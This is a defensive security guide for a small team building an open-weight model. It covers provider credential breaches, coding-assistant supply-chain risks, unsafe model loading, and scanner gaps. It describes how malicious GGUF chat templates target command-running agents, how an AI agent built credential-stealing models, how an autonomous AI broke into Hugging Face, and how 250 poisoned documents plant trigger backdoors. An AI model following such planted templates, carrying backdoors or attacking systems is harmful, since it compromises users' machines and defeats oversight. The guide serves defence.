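A team that protects its own credentials can still have them stolen from a company that stores them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by an autonomous AI system in July 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). A malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads, and the intruder collected credentials from that machine and moved to other systems. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

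In October an intruder broke into OpenCode Console, a web service through which teams share access to AI models. The attack didn't affect the open-source coding assistant that the same company makes. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) quotes an email in which OpenCode told users that the intruder had entered an old system it was shutting down and might have taken the provider keys saved there. OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected. They had to cancel and replace the keys at each provider themselves. Several reported charges of more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*.

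Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, had two break-ins that month. Fireworks first reported that someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and developers often keep keys in them. The company had found no evidence of access to models or training data, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). In an updated bulletin, it added billing details and, for some customers, model weights and datasets to the list of exposed data, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* (2026). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) says that some of the models were only partly built.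 Reports differ on which break-in exposed the weights.

Fireworks's customers couldn't rely on the early assessments. Notion, which makes a note-taking app, heard on 2 November that data at Fireworks was affected, but this was initially thought to be only synthetic test data. The confirmed list came on 8 November and included real chat transcripts, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). Notion had cut the connection and deleted its files on 3 November, but that didn't cancel any keys users had pasted into the chats.

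The example team would lose little if someone stole weights that it plans to publish anyway. But a leak of its unfiltered training data could expose personal details, so the team should remove them before uploading the data to any outside service.

Stolen keys can also be expensive. Wiz traced two keys taken from one of the platforms hit that autumn, and Infobae reports that someone tested both within 30 minutes. Heavy use began four days later for one key and seven days later for the other, so a normal bill on the second day doesn't show that a key is safe. The usage came to more than $100,000 at list prices over about 43 hours of heavy traffic, or at least $2,300 an hour. At that rate, the team's $5,000 would be gone in little more than two hours. A small account's usage limits would slow a thief, but a spending cap is more reliable.

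Refunds for charges on stolen AI keys depend on the provider. After a break-in at the hosting company Railway, thieves ran up an estimated $740,000 on customers' AI keys. Amazon and Google began refunding customers, but OpenRouter refused, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Railway promised to cover the charges that providers didn't refund.

### Coding assistants on the developer's machine

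AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor can read files, run commands and install packages with the developer's own permissions. They sometimes suggest a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can publish malware under the invented name. A lock file doesn't help, because it would record the malicious package. Developers should check a suggested package's age, maintainers and source code link on PyPI before installing it. This takes a minute or two and is easy to skip. Google's researchers think that faster development with assistants has probably reduced scrutiny of outside packages.

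Attackers who compromise a tool with broad permissions can reach other systems. In one case, they compromised Context.ai's Google Workspace connection and used it to enter the internal systems of Vercel, a hosting platform, where they reached some customers' environment variables (Trend Micro, 2026). The example team should refuse any AI tool that requires access to a whole email account or shared drive. A coding assistant should run in a container that holds only the project folder, and it should need approval before running commands or installing packages.

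Assistants also make secrets easier to find. The Nx malware used command-line assistants already on victims' machines to help search for keys, although the assistants' safeguards sometimes stopped it. The October LiteLLM malware looked for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. LiteLLM observed that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, so the token can end up in logs. LiteLLM first suspected that the stolen tokens had leaked this way, but Wang later traced the attack to the forgotten master key.

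Saved assistant sessions led to another attack. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of these sessions, some of which contained passwords or other credentials. An attacker obtained the key and used those credentials to get further into Cursor's systems, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026). On 29 October the attacker placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 users received it. The copy tried to give the attacker remote access, but an essential step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. This is a good reason not to work from an administrator account.

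Uninstalling the extension wasn't enough because it left other files behind. Cursor told affected users to disconnect the machine and run a repair script, and to rebuild the system if they couldn't be sure it was clean. They also had to change every credential on the machine from a different, trusted device, as Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports.

### A half-day plan for the example team

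The plan below should take about four hours. All three developers should do the first two rows together and can then divide the rest. Trusted publishing is not included because the team uploads weights and has no Python package. If the team later publishes one, it should set up trusted publishing before the first release.

| Minutes | Work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Add passkeys to email, Hugging Face and GitHub, and print recovery codes | Nobody can log in with a password alone, and two people can take down a release |
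| 35 | Delete old tokens, create a read-only one for training, and cap spending on paid AI keys | A written list shows every key, what it can do and where to cancel it |
| 30 | Run Gitleaks on every repository and its history | The team has cancelled every key that Gitleaks found, as well as deleting it from the code |
| 45 | Create a lock file with uv and set the one-week delay | A fresh machine installs the same packages from the lock file |
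| 25 | Delete unneeded build jobs and run zizmor on the others | The remaining jobs have read-only rights and pin outside code to a commit hash |
| 45 | Write a set-up script for the rented training machine | The machine works with only the read-only token on it |
| 20 | Restrict coding assistants to the project folder and turn on approval for commands | An assistant cannot open a test file in the home folder |

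The developers should keep a paper copy of the key list with the recovery codes. If malware gets onto their laptops, they will need to work through that list from a clean device.

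## Checking models, code and data taken from others

The example team's rented training machine holds only a read-only token. The team now has to put other people's files on it: an 8-billion-parameter base model, possibly Python code that comes with the model, and a dataset. Several parts of a model repository can run code on the computer that loads it, and most checks cover only some of those parts.

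### How loading a model can run code

A pickle file is a small program, a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Typical instructions are "make a list", "put this number in it" and "import this function and call it with these values". Python has to call functions to rebuild many kinds of object, but the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can pick one that runs system commands. Python follows the instructions in order as it loads the file, so the attacker's command may run before the user finds out whether the file contains a working model. PyTorch, the library behind most open language models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, usually in files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth.

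Safetensors removes this risk. The file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest is plain numbers. A program loads the file by copying those numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to run. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. If a base model exists only as pickle, someone has to load it once to convert it, which they should do on a machine they can erase afterwards.

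A safetensors file holds a model's weights but not its architecture, the series of calculations that uses them. For established architectures, Hugging Face's transformers library already has the code, and the repository needs only a configuration file with the architecture's name and dimensions. A new design, for instance one that tracks word positions differently, isn't in the library yet, so its makers put Python files in the repository. If the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, transformers downloads those files (the remote code) and runs them with all the user's permissions. This can happen before it reads any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors doesn't protect the user from this code.

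Chat templates are another possible route for an attack. A template combines the instructions, the user's messages and the earlier replies into the single text that a language model reads. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small language with loops and conditions. If the software that fills in a template doesn't isolate it, a malicious template can run code on the machine. Even an isolated template can add hidden instructions to a conversation, perhaps only when the user types a particular phrase.

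Templates matter most in GGUF, the format that programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama use to run models on ordinary computers. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains that a GGUF file can contain a template and system instructions as well as weights. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a hub page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, so developers should read the template in the file itself. A GGUF file can also have extra data after the last block of weights. These programs ignore that data, but an attacker can store malware there and find another way to start it.

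None of these formats protects against a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model is made of ordinary numbers.

### Weights-only loading in PyTorch

PyTorch has a weights-only mode for people who still need pickle files. It accepts arrays of numbers and a few simple types, and blocks all other imports. It has been the default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed that a specially made file could run code in versions up to 2.5.1 even with this mode on (CVE-2025-32434), so developers who had followed the official advice were exposed. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw. In January 2026 PyTorch disclosed another flaw (CVE-2026-24747), which let a file corrupt memory and possibly run code in versions before 2.10. The common advice to use "2.6 or later" is therefore out of date. The team should check which version its lock file specifies and update it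 if it is older than 2.10.

When weights-only mode blocks a file, the error message includes a note that the file will probably load with the mode turned off. A tired developer may well turn it off, but it's safer to look for a safetensors version of the same model.

### Remote code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues studied how many models on Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub come with remote code, and what that code looks like. On most of these hubs, they counted a repository if it had a custom-code tag or contained Python files with the names that loading software looks for. OpenMMLab has its own loading library, so they included all 16 of its repositories. Their counts total 46,097 repositories, which they describe as around 45,000.

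These repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which ones could run while a model loads, kept those 67,009 files, and ran three free code analysers on them. Bandit looks for risky calls and passwords written into the code, Semgrep matches code against a library of patterns, and CodeQL builds a database of the code to follow data from one part to another.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Share of the hub | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep | Flagged by CodeQL |
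|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% |

Most of the flags are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were assert statements, which seldom matter for security, and 98% of CodeQL's alerts came from one rule about how code compares secrets. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that most repositories have weak defensive coding, but their counts don't support this for Hugging Face, where no analyser flagged more than 7.7% of repositories.

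More worryingly, Semgrep found that about 65% of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face involved unsafe loading of saved data, mostly pickle, and another 19% involved `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. A developer who carefully picks a model with safetensors weights could therefore still load a pickle file through the model's remote code.

The researchers also searched for malware using 7,657 rules for YARA, a tool that compares files with known signatures. The rules matched 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. More than four fifths of the matches were for a 3D-drawing file format, and many of the others were for code that checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. Both malware and some legitimate software make such checks, so this part of the study didn't show that any of the repositories were malicious. The search couldn't rule out malware either, because signatures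 miss new malware.

ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit found nothing in the code that runs when a model loads. These tools mainly inspect saved model files, so a clean result is little evidence that the Python files next to the weights are safe.

In October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs with documented automatic scanning of uploads. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand, and PyTorch Hub asked users to confirm that they trusted a repository. No hub fully isolated remote code while a model loaded. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm an organisation's identity but don't mean that anyone has audited its models.

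Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions: 297 pull requests, 222 issues and 27 discussions on GitHub, 39 threads on Hugging Face's forum and 27 posts on Stack Overflow. Some developers thought the trust setting only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a model to a fixed version. Many just wanted a model to load and were frustrated when a hosting service blocked remote code or a pipeline ignored the setting. Some refused to enable it and edited the model's files by hand, which creates maintenance problems. The researchers found these posts by searching for the setting's name, so the sample shows the range of problems but not how common each one is.

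The example team should refuse remote code. More than 98% of the models on Hugging Face come without it, and the transformers library often adds popular new architectures after their release. If the developers need a model with remote code, they should read every Python file and pin the exact commit they read. The model's configuration can also point to code in a different repository, which needs its own pin.

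### What the safety labels covered

In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that developers describe as safe stop a malicious model from running code. They examined five widely used machine-learning frameworks and five hubs, then looked for flaws in the options described as both secure and able to store a complete model in one file. They found six new flaws: three in Keras, a library for building neural networks, and three in Skops, which saves models made with scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning.

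Keras has a "safe mode" that blocks one known danger, Python code stored inside a layer of the model. The researchers found that they could get around it by listing an ordinary Python function as a layer in the model's configuration file. After Keras fixed that, they used Keras's internal functions to switch safe mode off during loading. They also found that Keras ignored the setting, without warning, for files in an older format. Google's security team declined to fix this last flaw and said it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

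Skops lists the unfamiliar parts of a model for the user to approve. In two of the flaws, it checked one part of a file's description but acted on another, so a user could approve something harmless and load something else. In the third, a feature for writing model descriptions silently switched to a pickle-based loader when the file wasn't in the Skops format. Versions 0.12 and 0.13 fixed all three.

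Keras and Skops describe models in JSON, a plain-text data format that people often assume is safe. But the libraries turn those descriptions back into working Python objects, which gives an attacker much the same opportunity as pickle. PyTorch's weights-only mode avoids much of this risk by loading only numbers, but users must then get the architecture from somewhere else, which can bring in untrusted code. Digregorio and colleagues didn't test safetensors or GGUF, so their results don't directly cover the formats the example team is most likely to use.

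The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised their average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about hidden code fell from 44 to 8. PyTorch's weights-only mode raised comfort from 5.9 to 7.0. Nearly three quarters said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners. The sample is small and came from social media and personal contacts, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

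### How scanners work and what they miss

Many scanners use a list of forbidden calls. PickleScan, for instance, reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks which functions they import. An attacker can evade such a scanner with one useful function that isn't on the list. In 2025 the security firm Sonatype reported that PickleScan's list lacked pip, so a file could install a malicious package without a warning. PickleScan's developers then added it. Trail of Bits' free tool Fickling can instead flag any import that isn't on a list of known harmless ones. This should miss fewer malicious files, but it will raise more alarms about unusual models.

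Signature scanners such as ClamAV look for pieces of known malware. They are fast and free but usually miss new attacks. Other scanners do a test run, loading the model on an isolated machine and monitoring what it does. A test run can catch malicious code that has no known signature, but the malware may wait before acting or stay inactive if it detects a virtual machine.

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their test models to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, several weeks after their flaws became public. Seven of the files were malicious and four were harmless.

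| Scanner on Hugging Face | Malicious files flagged, out of 7 | Harmless files flagged, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ClamAV | 0 | 0 |
| Protect AI | 3, one only as "suspicious" | 2, both as "suspicious" |
| JFrog | 3 | 2 |
| Hugging Face's final label | 4 | 2 |

Only one of the seven was a pickle file, so PickleScan was unlikely to detect the others. It missed the pickle file because of its .skops extension, but caught it when the researchers gave it a usual pickle extension. Two malicious Skops files received the final label "Safe" although none of the scanners supported the format. Another never got a final label because one scan stayed in the queue. Both false alarms were Keras models with harmless custom code. Eleven files are too few to estimate error rates for the whole hub, but they show that the hub can label a file "Safe" when none of its scanners can check it.

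Attackers have also evaded these scanners in practice. heise online's *Hugging Face: Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* describes models, found by the security firm ReversingLabs in 2025, whose pickle files contained malicious instructions followed by damaged data. Python ran the instructions before it reached the damage, but PickleScan tried to validate the whole file first and failed. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports a model that stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. When it was discovered, every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not yet run. The malicious file used an old PyTorch format that scanners were known to handle badly.

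Flagging a model as unsafe doesn't always block downloads either. In May, Ali (*Malicious ML Model Report*, 2026) found a model that Hugging Face had flagged but that anyone could still download.

False alarms are a problem at scale too. According to figures quoted by Digregorio and colleagues, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. They also cite a three-month monitoring study that found 91 malicious models. The counts come from different methods and periods, but the gap suggests that most flags reflect risky formats or coding habits rather than attacks. Small teams can avoid many of these alarms by choosing safetensors models without remote code.

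These free tools cover most of what a small team will download:

- PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling check pickle files. ModelScan and ModelAudit also cover some other model formats.
- Bandit and Semgrep help a reviewer find risky lines in remote code, though they look mainly for mistakes and won't reliably recognise malware.
- ClamAV checks for known malware in any extra files.
- gguf-radar checks the template and the extra data in GGUF files without running the model.

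### Three attacks from 2026

According to HiddenLayer's report, the forged OpenAI Privacy Filter of May 2026 copied the original's description but told users to download the repository and run a script. The attack didn't need a flaw in any model format, and safetensors and weights-only loading can't protect someone who runs an attacker's script by hand. The script fetched its harmful part from another website, so the attacker could change that part without touching the repository, and a scan of the repository wouldn't find it.

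The forgery's likes were probably inflated along with its downloads, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed two patterns that looked automatic. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with nearly identical malware, some named after well-known models. Attackers can fake popularity on a much larger scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that in late November JFrog found a group of GitHub repositories promoting fake game cheats that had exchanged about 340,000 stars.

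JFrog's report *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, published on 24 November, describes another attack on Hugging Face users. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent built a fake Llama model that stole credentials from any machine that loaded it. The model combined remote code, pickle files and a malicious chat template. Weights-only loading in PyTorch 2.6 or later would have blocked the pickle files, and transformers' isolated template system would have blocked the template, but the remote code would still have run for anyone who enabled it. About five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights and no pickle file for a scanner to find. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model.

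Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. The malware sent what it stole to a repository on Hugging Face, so a rule that let the training machine contact only Hugging Face would not have stopped the theft. Disconnecting the machine from the network after the download would have.

Düzgün found the GGUF attack by scanning Hugging Face, and published the scan through a project called Malspark on 27 November. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scan included 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. Five were malicious, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two hid a Windows program after the weights, and the other three had templates aimed at AI agents that can run commands. In Düzgün's tests, antivirus engines and pickle scanners missed the files.

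Accounts differ on how the hidden program started. Faisal writes that the altered template made the model begin each reply with a command, which a user or an agent then had to run. The Japanese news site Gigazine (2026) reports that the malware ran once an application loaded the new template, and gives earlier upload dates. Faisal's version fits better with how programs that load GGUF files work, since they ignore data after the weights. Both agree that the attacker changed the templates on 26 November, days after the upload. A developer who checked the files on the first day and downloaded them again after the change would have received a different template, so a check covers only the exact version examined.

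Hugging Face disabled the five repositories, but a copy of one was still available from Ollama's library when Faisal wrote. Five in 226,310 is a tiny share, but the rest of the hub isn't necessarily clean. The credential-stealing models that JFrog found, for instance, were already gone by the time of the scan. Another audit, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models and no false alarms, but these are the maker's own figures and have not been independently checked.

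### Code and altered files in datasets

Datasets can carry code too. Some older ones come with a Python script that downloads and arranges the data, and this script is as risky as a model's remote code. Hugging Face's datasets library stopped supporting such scripts in version 4, released in July 2025, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face still began with a malicious dataset. The company's first explanation, reported in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, included a remote-code loader. A later timeline, which Elastic summarises, instead describes a data file that exposed files on the server and then a malicious template in the dataset's configuration. The team should download plain data files, such as Parquet, CSV or JSON Lines, and avoid anything that needs a script.

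The team should then write a provenance record that gives each source's address, exact version, download date, licence and file hash. The record should also state who wrote or labelled the examples, whether a model generated any of them, and what the team changed. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted over 70% of the licences and often got the others wrong. The team should therefore trace a dataset back to its original publisher, especially if someone has merged several collections into one.

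Hashes matter most for datasets that consist of web links, because the content behind a link can change after the publisher has checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a large image dataset by spending about 60 dollars on expired web addresses. If the publisher supplies a hash for each item, a user can discard everything that has changed. But a hash can't reveal data that was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash.

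### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, as people used to assume (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That requirement would make large models hard to poison. The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. Into this data they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

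The attack worked reliably at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this didn't protect it. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which is the size the example team uses.

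The experiment taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour and not a very harmful one. The researchers don't know whether 250 documents would be enough to teach something more complex, such as writing insecure code, or to poison much larger models. Further training on clean data also weakened some of the backdoors. Still, almost anyone can put 250 documents on the web, so a team can't assume that a huge training set has diluted any poison in its base model.

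The team has no reliable way to find such a backdoor. Microsoft researchers described a scanner for backdoored language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), but it works best when a trigger produces one fixed output. Choosing a base model from a maker with a known identity and a documented training process lowers the risk somewhat. If the maker also publishes its training data, others can look for planted text, though the data can run to trillions of words, too many for anyone to read in full.

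### Looking for poison in the fine-tuning data

The team has much more control over its fine-tuning data. If it has 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, it can start with a script that removes duplicates and lists unusual phrases that appear in many examples, because a trigger phrase has to recur for the model to learn it. The team can also use the base model to score how improbable each answer is. Gibberish gets an extreme score, so it is easy to spot. Scoring all 20,000 pairs should take less than an hour on a rented graphics card and cost about 2 dollars. Neither check will reliably catch fluent answers that use a common word as the trigger.

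The developers should also read a random sample of the 20,000 examples. If 250 are poisoned, a sample of 200 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. If only 50 are poisoned, the chance is about 40%, and raising it to 95% would mean reading nearly 1,200 examples. At 20 seconds each, that would take each of the three developers a little over two hours, and they would still have to recognise a poisoned example when they saw it. It helps to group the data by source or contributor first, then read more from the sources the team knows least about. These checks are for finding planted examples, and filtering data to limit a model's harmful capabilities is a separate job.

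### A decision sequence for one model and one dataset

The team can follow these steps for the base model:

1. Find the model through its maker's own website and follow the link to the hub. Ignore download counts, likes and trending lists.
2. Check that the repository has safetensors weights and that transformers supports the architecture without remote code. If either is missing, choose another model.
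3. Read the instructions on the model's page. If they ask users to run a script or paste in a command that the maker's own documentation doesn't mention, stop.
4. Record the full commit hash. Download only the weights, configuration and tokenizer files from that commit, and compare their hashes or signatures with the maker's if it publishes them.
5. Look at the hub's scan results and run ModelAudit. Stop if there is a warning that the team can't explain. If there is no warning, continue with the other checks.
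6. Read the chat template in the downloaded files. It should only arrange messages, so treat any web address, command or condition that depends on a user's words as a reason to stop.
7. Disconnect the training machine from the network and load the model with remote code off and `use_safetensors=True`, which makes transformers refuse pickle weights.

For the dataset, the sequence continues:

8. Download plain data files from a fixed version and refuse any loading script.
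9. Fill in the provenance record. If nobody can say where a large part of the data came from, leave that part out.
10. Remove duplicates, run the phrase and surprise checks, and read the random sample.
11. If an example looks planted, remove everything from the same source, because the attacker probably added more.
12. Save the cleaned data as a new file, record its hash and train only on that file.

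If the team later updates the base model or the dataset, it should repeat the checks on the new version.

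## Building safeguards into a model whose weights will be public

The example team now has a checked base model and a cleaned fine-tuning set. It also wants the finished model not to help with serious harm, even though anyone who downloads the weights can change them. A builder can keep dangerous subjects out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or ship a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the model's inputs or outputs for unwanted content.

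| Safeguard | Who can add it, and at what cost | What it stops | What tampering does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Whoever trains the base model, for a small share of the training cost | Answers that depend on knowledge the model never learned | It outlasts the other two, but fails if the user supplies the missing facts |
| Refusal training | Any fine-tuner, with a few hundred extra examples | Plain harmful requests | A short round of further training removes it |
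| Guard model | Anyone, with no training but more memory and slower replies | Many harmful requests and answers, in applications that leave it on | The user simply leaves it out |

### How a two-stage data filter works

Because knowledge is hard to remove from a trained model, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed dangerous text from the data before pretraining, the first and largest round of training. They wanted to keep out knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they tested for that knowledge with harmless questions on closely related biology. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, using all the data for one model and filtered versions for the others.

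Their filter has two stages:

1. **Blocklist.** A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject. A simple program then searched the training data for those terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents needed no further check.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read the remaining text and estimated how likely each document was to be about the unwanted subject. The filter dropped documents above a set threshold. A leaflet that tells people to cover their coughs should survive this stage even if it mentions pathogens.

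The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. That is a small extra cost for anyone already paying for pretraining, but it is more than the example team's whole budget. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics cards, or 2,880 card-hours, which comes to $5,760 at $2 per card-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues tried a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter removed every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both filters removed a lot of harmless biology text, because the researchers preferred losing harmless text to missing harmful text.

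The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On questions about the unwanted biology, they scored close to chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The ordinary multiple-choice version was a weaker test because always picking the longest answer got 46% of the original questions right. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

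They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens on the unwanted subject, over 10,000 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but stayed well below the unfiltered model, and they withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back at all, although it quickly undid the other safeguards. This may be the most useful result for the three developers, because they also fine-tune on harmless data.

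It is less clear whether 10,000 steps would stop a serious attacker. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computation is cheap, but argue that good training text on a dangerous subject is hard to get. The fairly harmless documents and questions they used come from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

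### When the user supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself.

Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when a forbidden subject comes up. This did stop models from using the abstract, and adding it to a filtered model gave the best protection overall. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

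In 2025 the researchers thought this gap had limited importance, because a person who can search for the dangerous text can read it without a model. The paper's lead author now disagrees. O'Brien (2026) writes that filtering alone is not enough for open weights and that he worries his paper painted "a too rosy picture". AI agents help him get much more done even though he knows how to code, and he now expects they would also help someone who already has the relevant documents.

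Filtering training data also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing behavior such as rudeness. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into producing it than models that saw it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text because neither requires precise facts. Facts about a pathogen, by contrast, come from a small set of documents that a filter can find.

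### Why the filter in gpt-oss appeared to fail

OpenAI reported a much less encouraging result for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. To test whether this had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They removed refusals from both models before giving them biology tests. gpt-oss scored no lower in biology than its general ability would predict.

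This is a real negative result, but it is narrower than it first appears because the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the biology datasets. A model trained on half of a large collection can still learn most of what is in it. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed every document its blocklist caught. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that affected their scores, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filter, and complain that developers seldom publish enough of them for a proper comparison.

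Later experiments mostly support thorough filtering, but they used small models or substitute subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They hid only the medical words and passages rather than dropping whole documents. Their largest model was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Dropping whole documents was equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one, contrary to the common worry that a model must understand a danger before it can decline to help.

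In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data for a billion-parameter model and also trained the model to get worse at such text during pretraining. Bringing the model up to an unfiltered model's level on medical articles then took over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone. No maker of a large open model is known to use the method yet.

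Filtering looks less durable in protein models, which are specialised tools for biologists. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), models of 35 million to 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins got worse at viral proteins but stayed good at others. However, according to the summary from the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), this protection does not necessarily last once someone fine-tunes the model.

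Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology knowledge because it also helps people write and repair ordinary software. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the figures. If they are right, the filtered model still beat its predecessor.

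Developers of open models disagree about how much to rely on filtering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts it among the most durable defences but advises combining it with others. Thinking Machines, which publishes open-weight models, calls it "an active research question rather than an established solution" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

### What a team that only fine-tunes can do

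The example team cannot filter the data its base model has already been trained on, but it can choose a base model whose maker filtered the data, if one suits its purpose. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public and about the right size, but their makers built them for research, not to compete with other models of that size, and did not train them to follow instructions.

For other candidates, the developers can look in the model's documentation for four things:

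- which subjects the maker filtered out
- how much text it removed
- how the filtered model scored against an unfiltered one
- whether anyone repeated the test after fine-tuning

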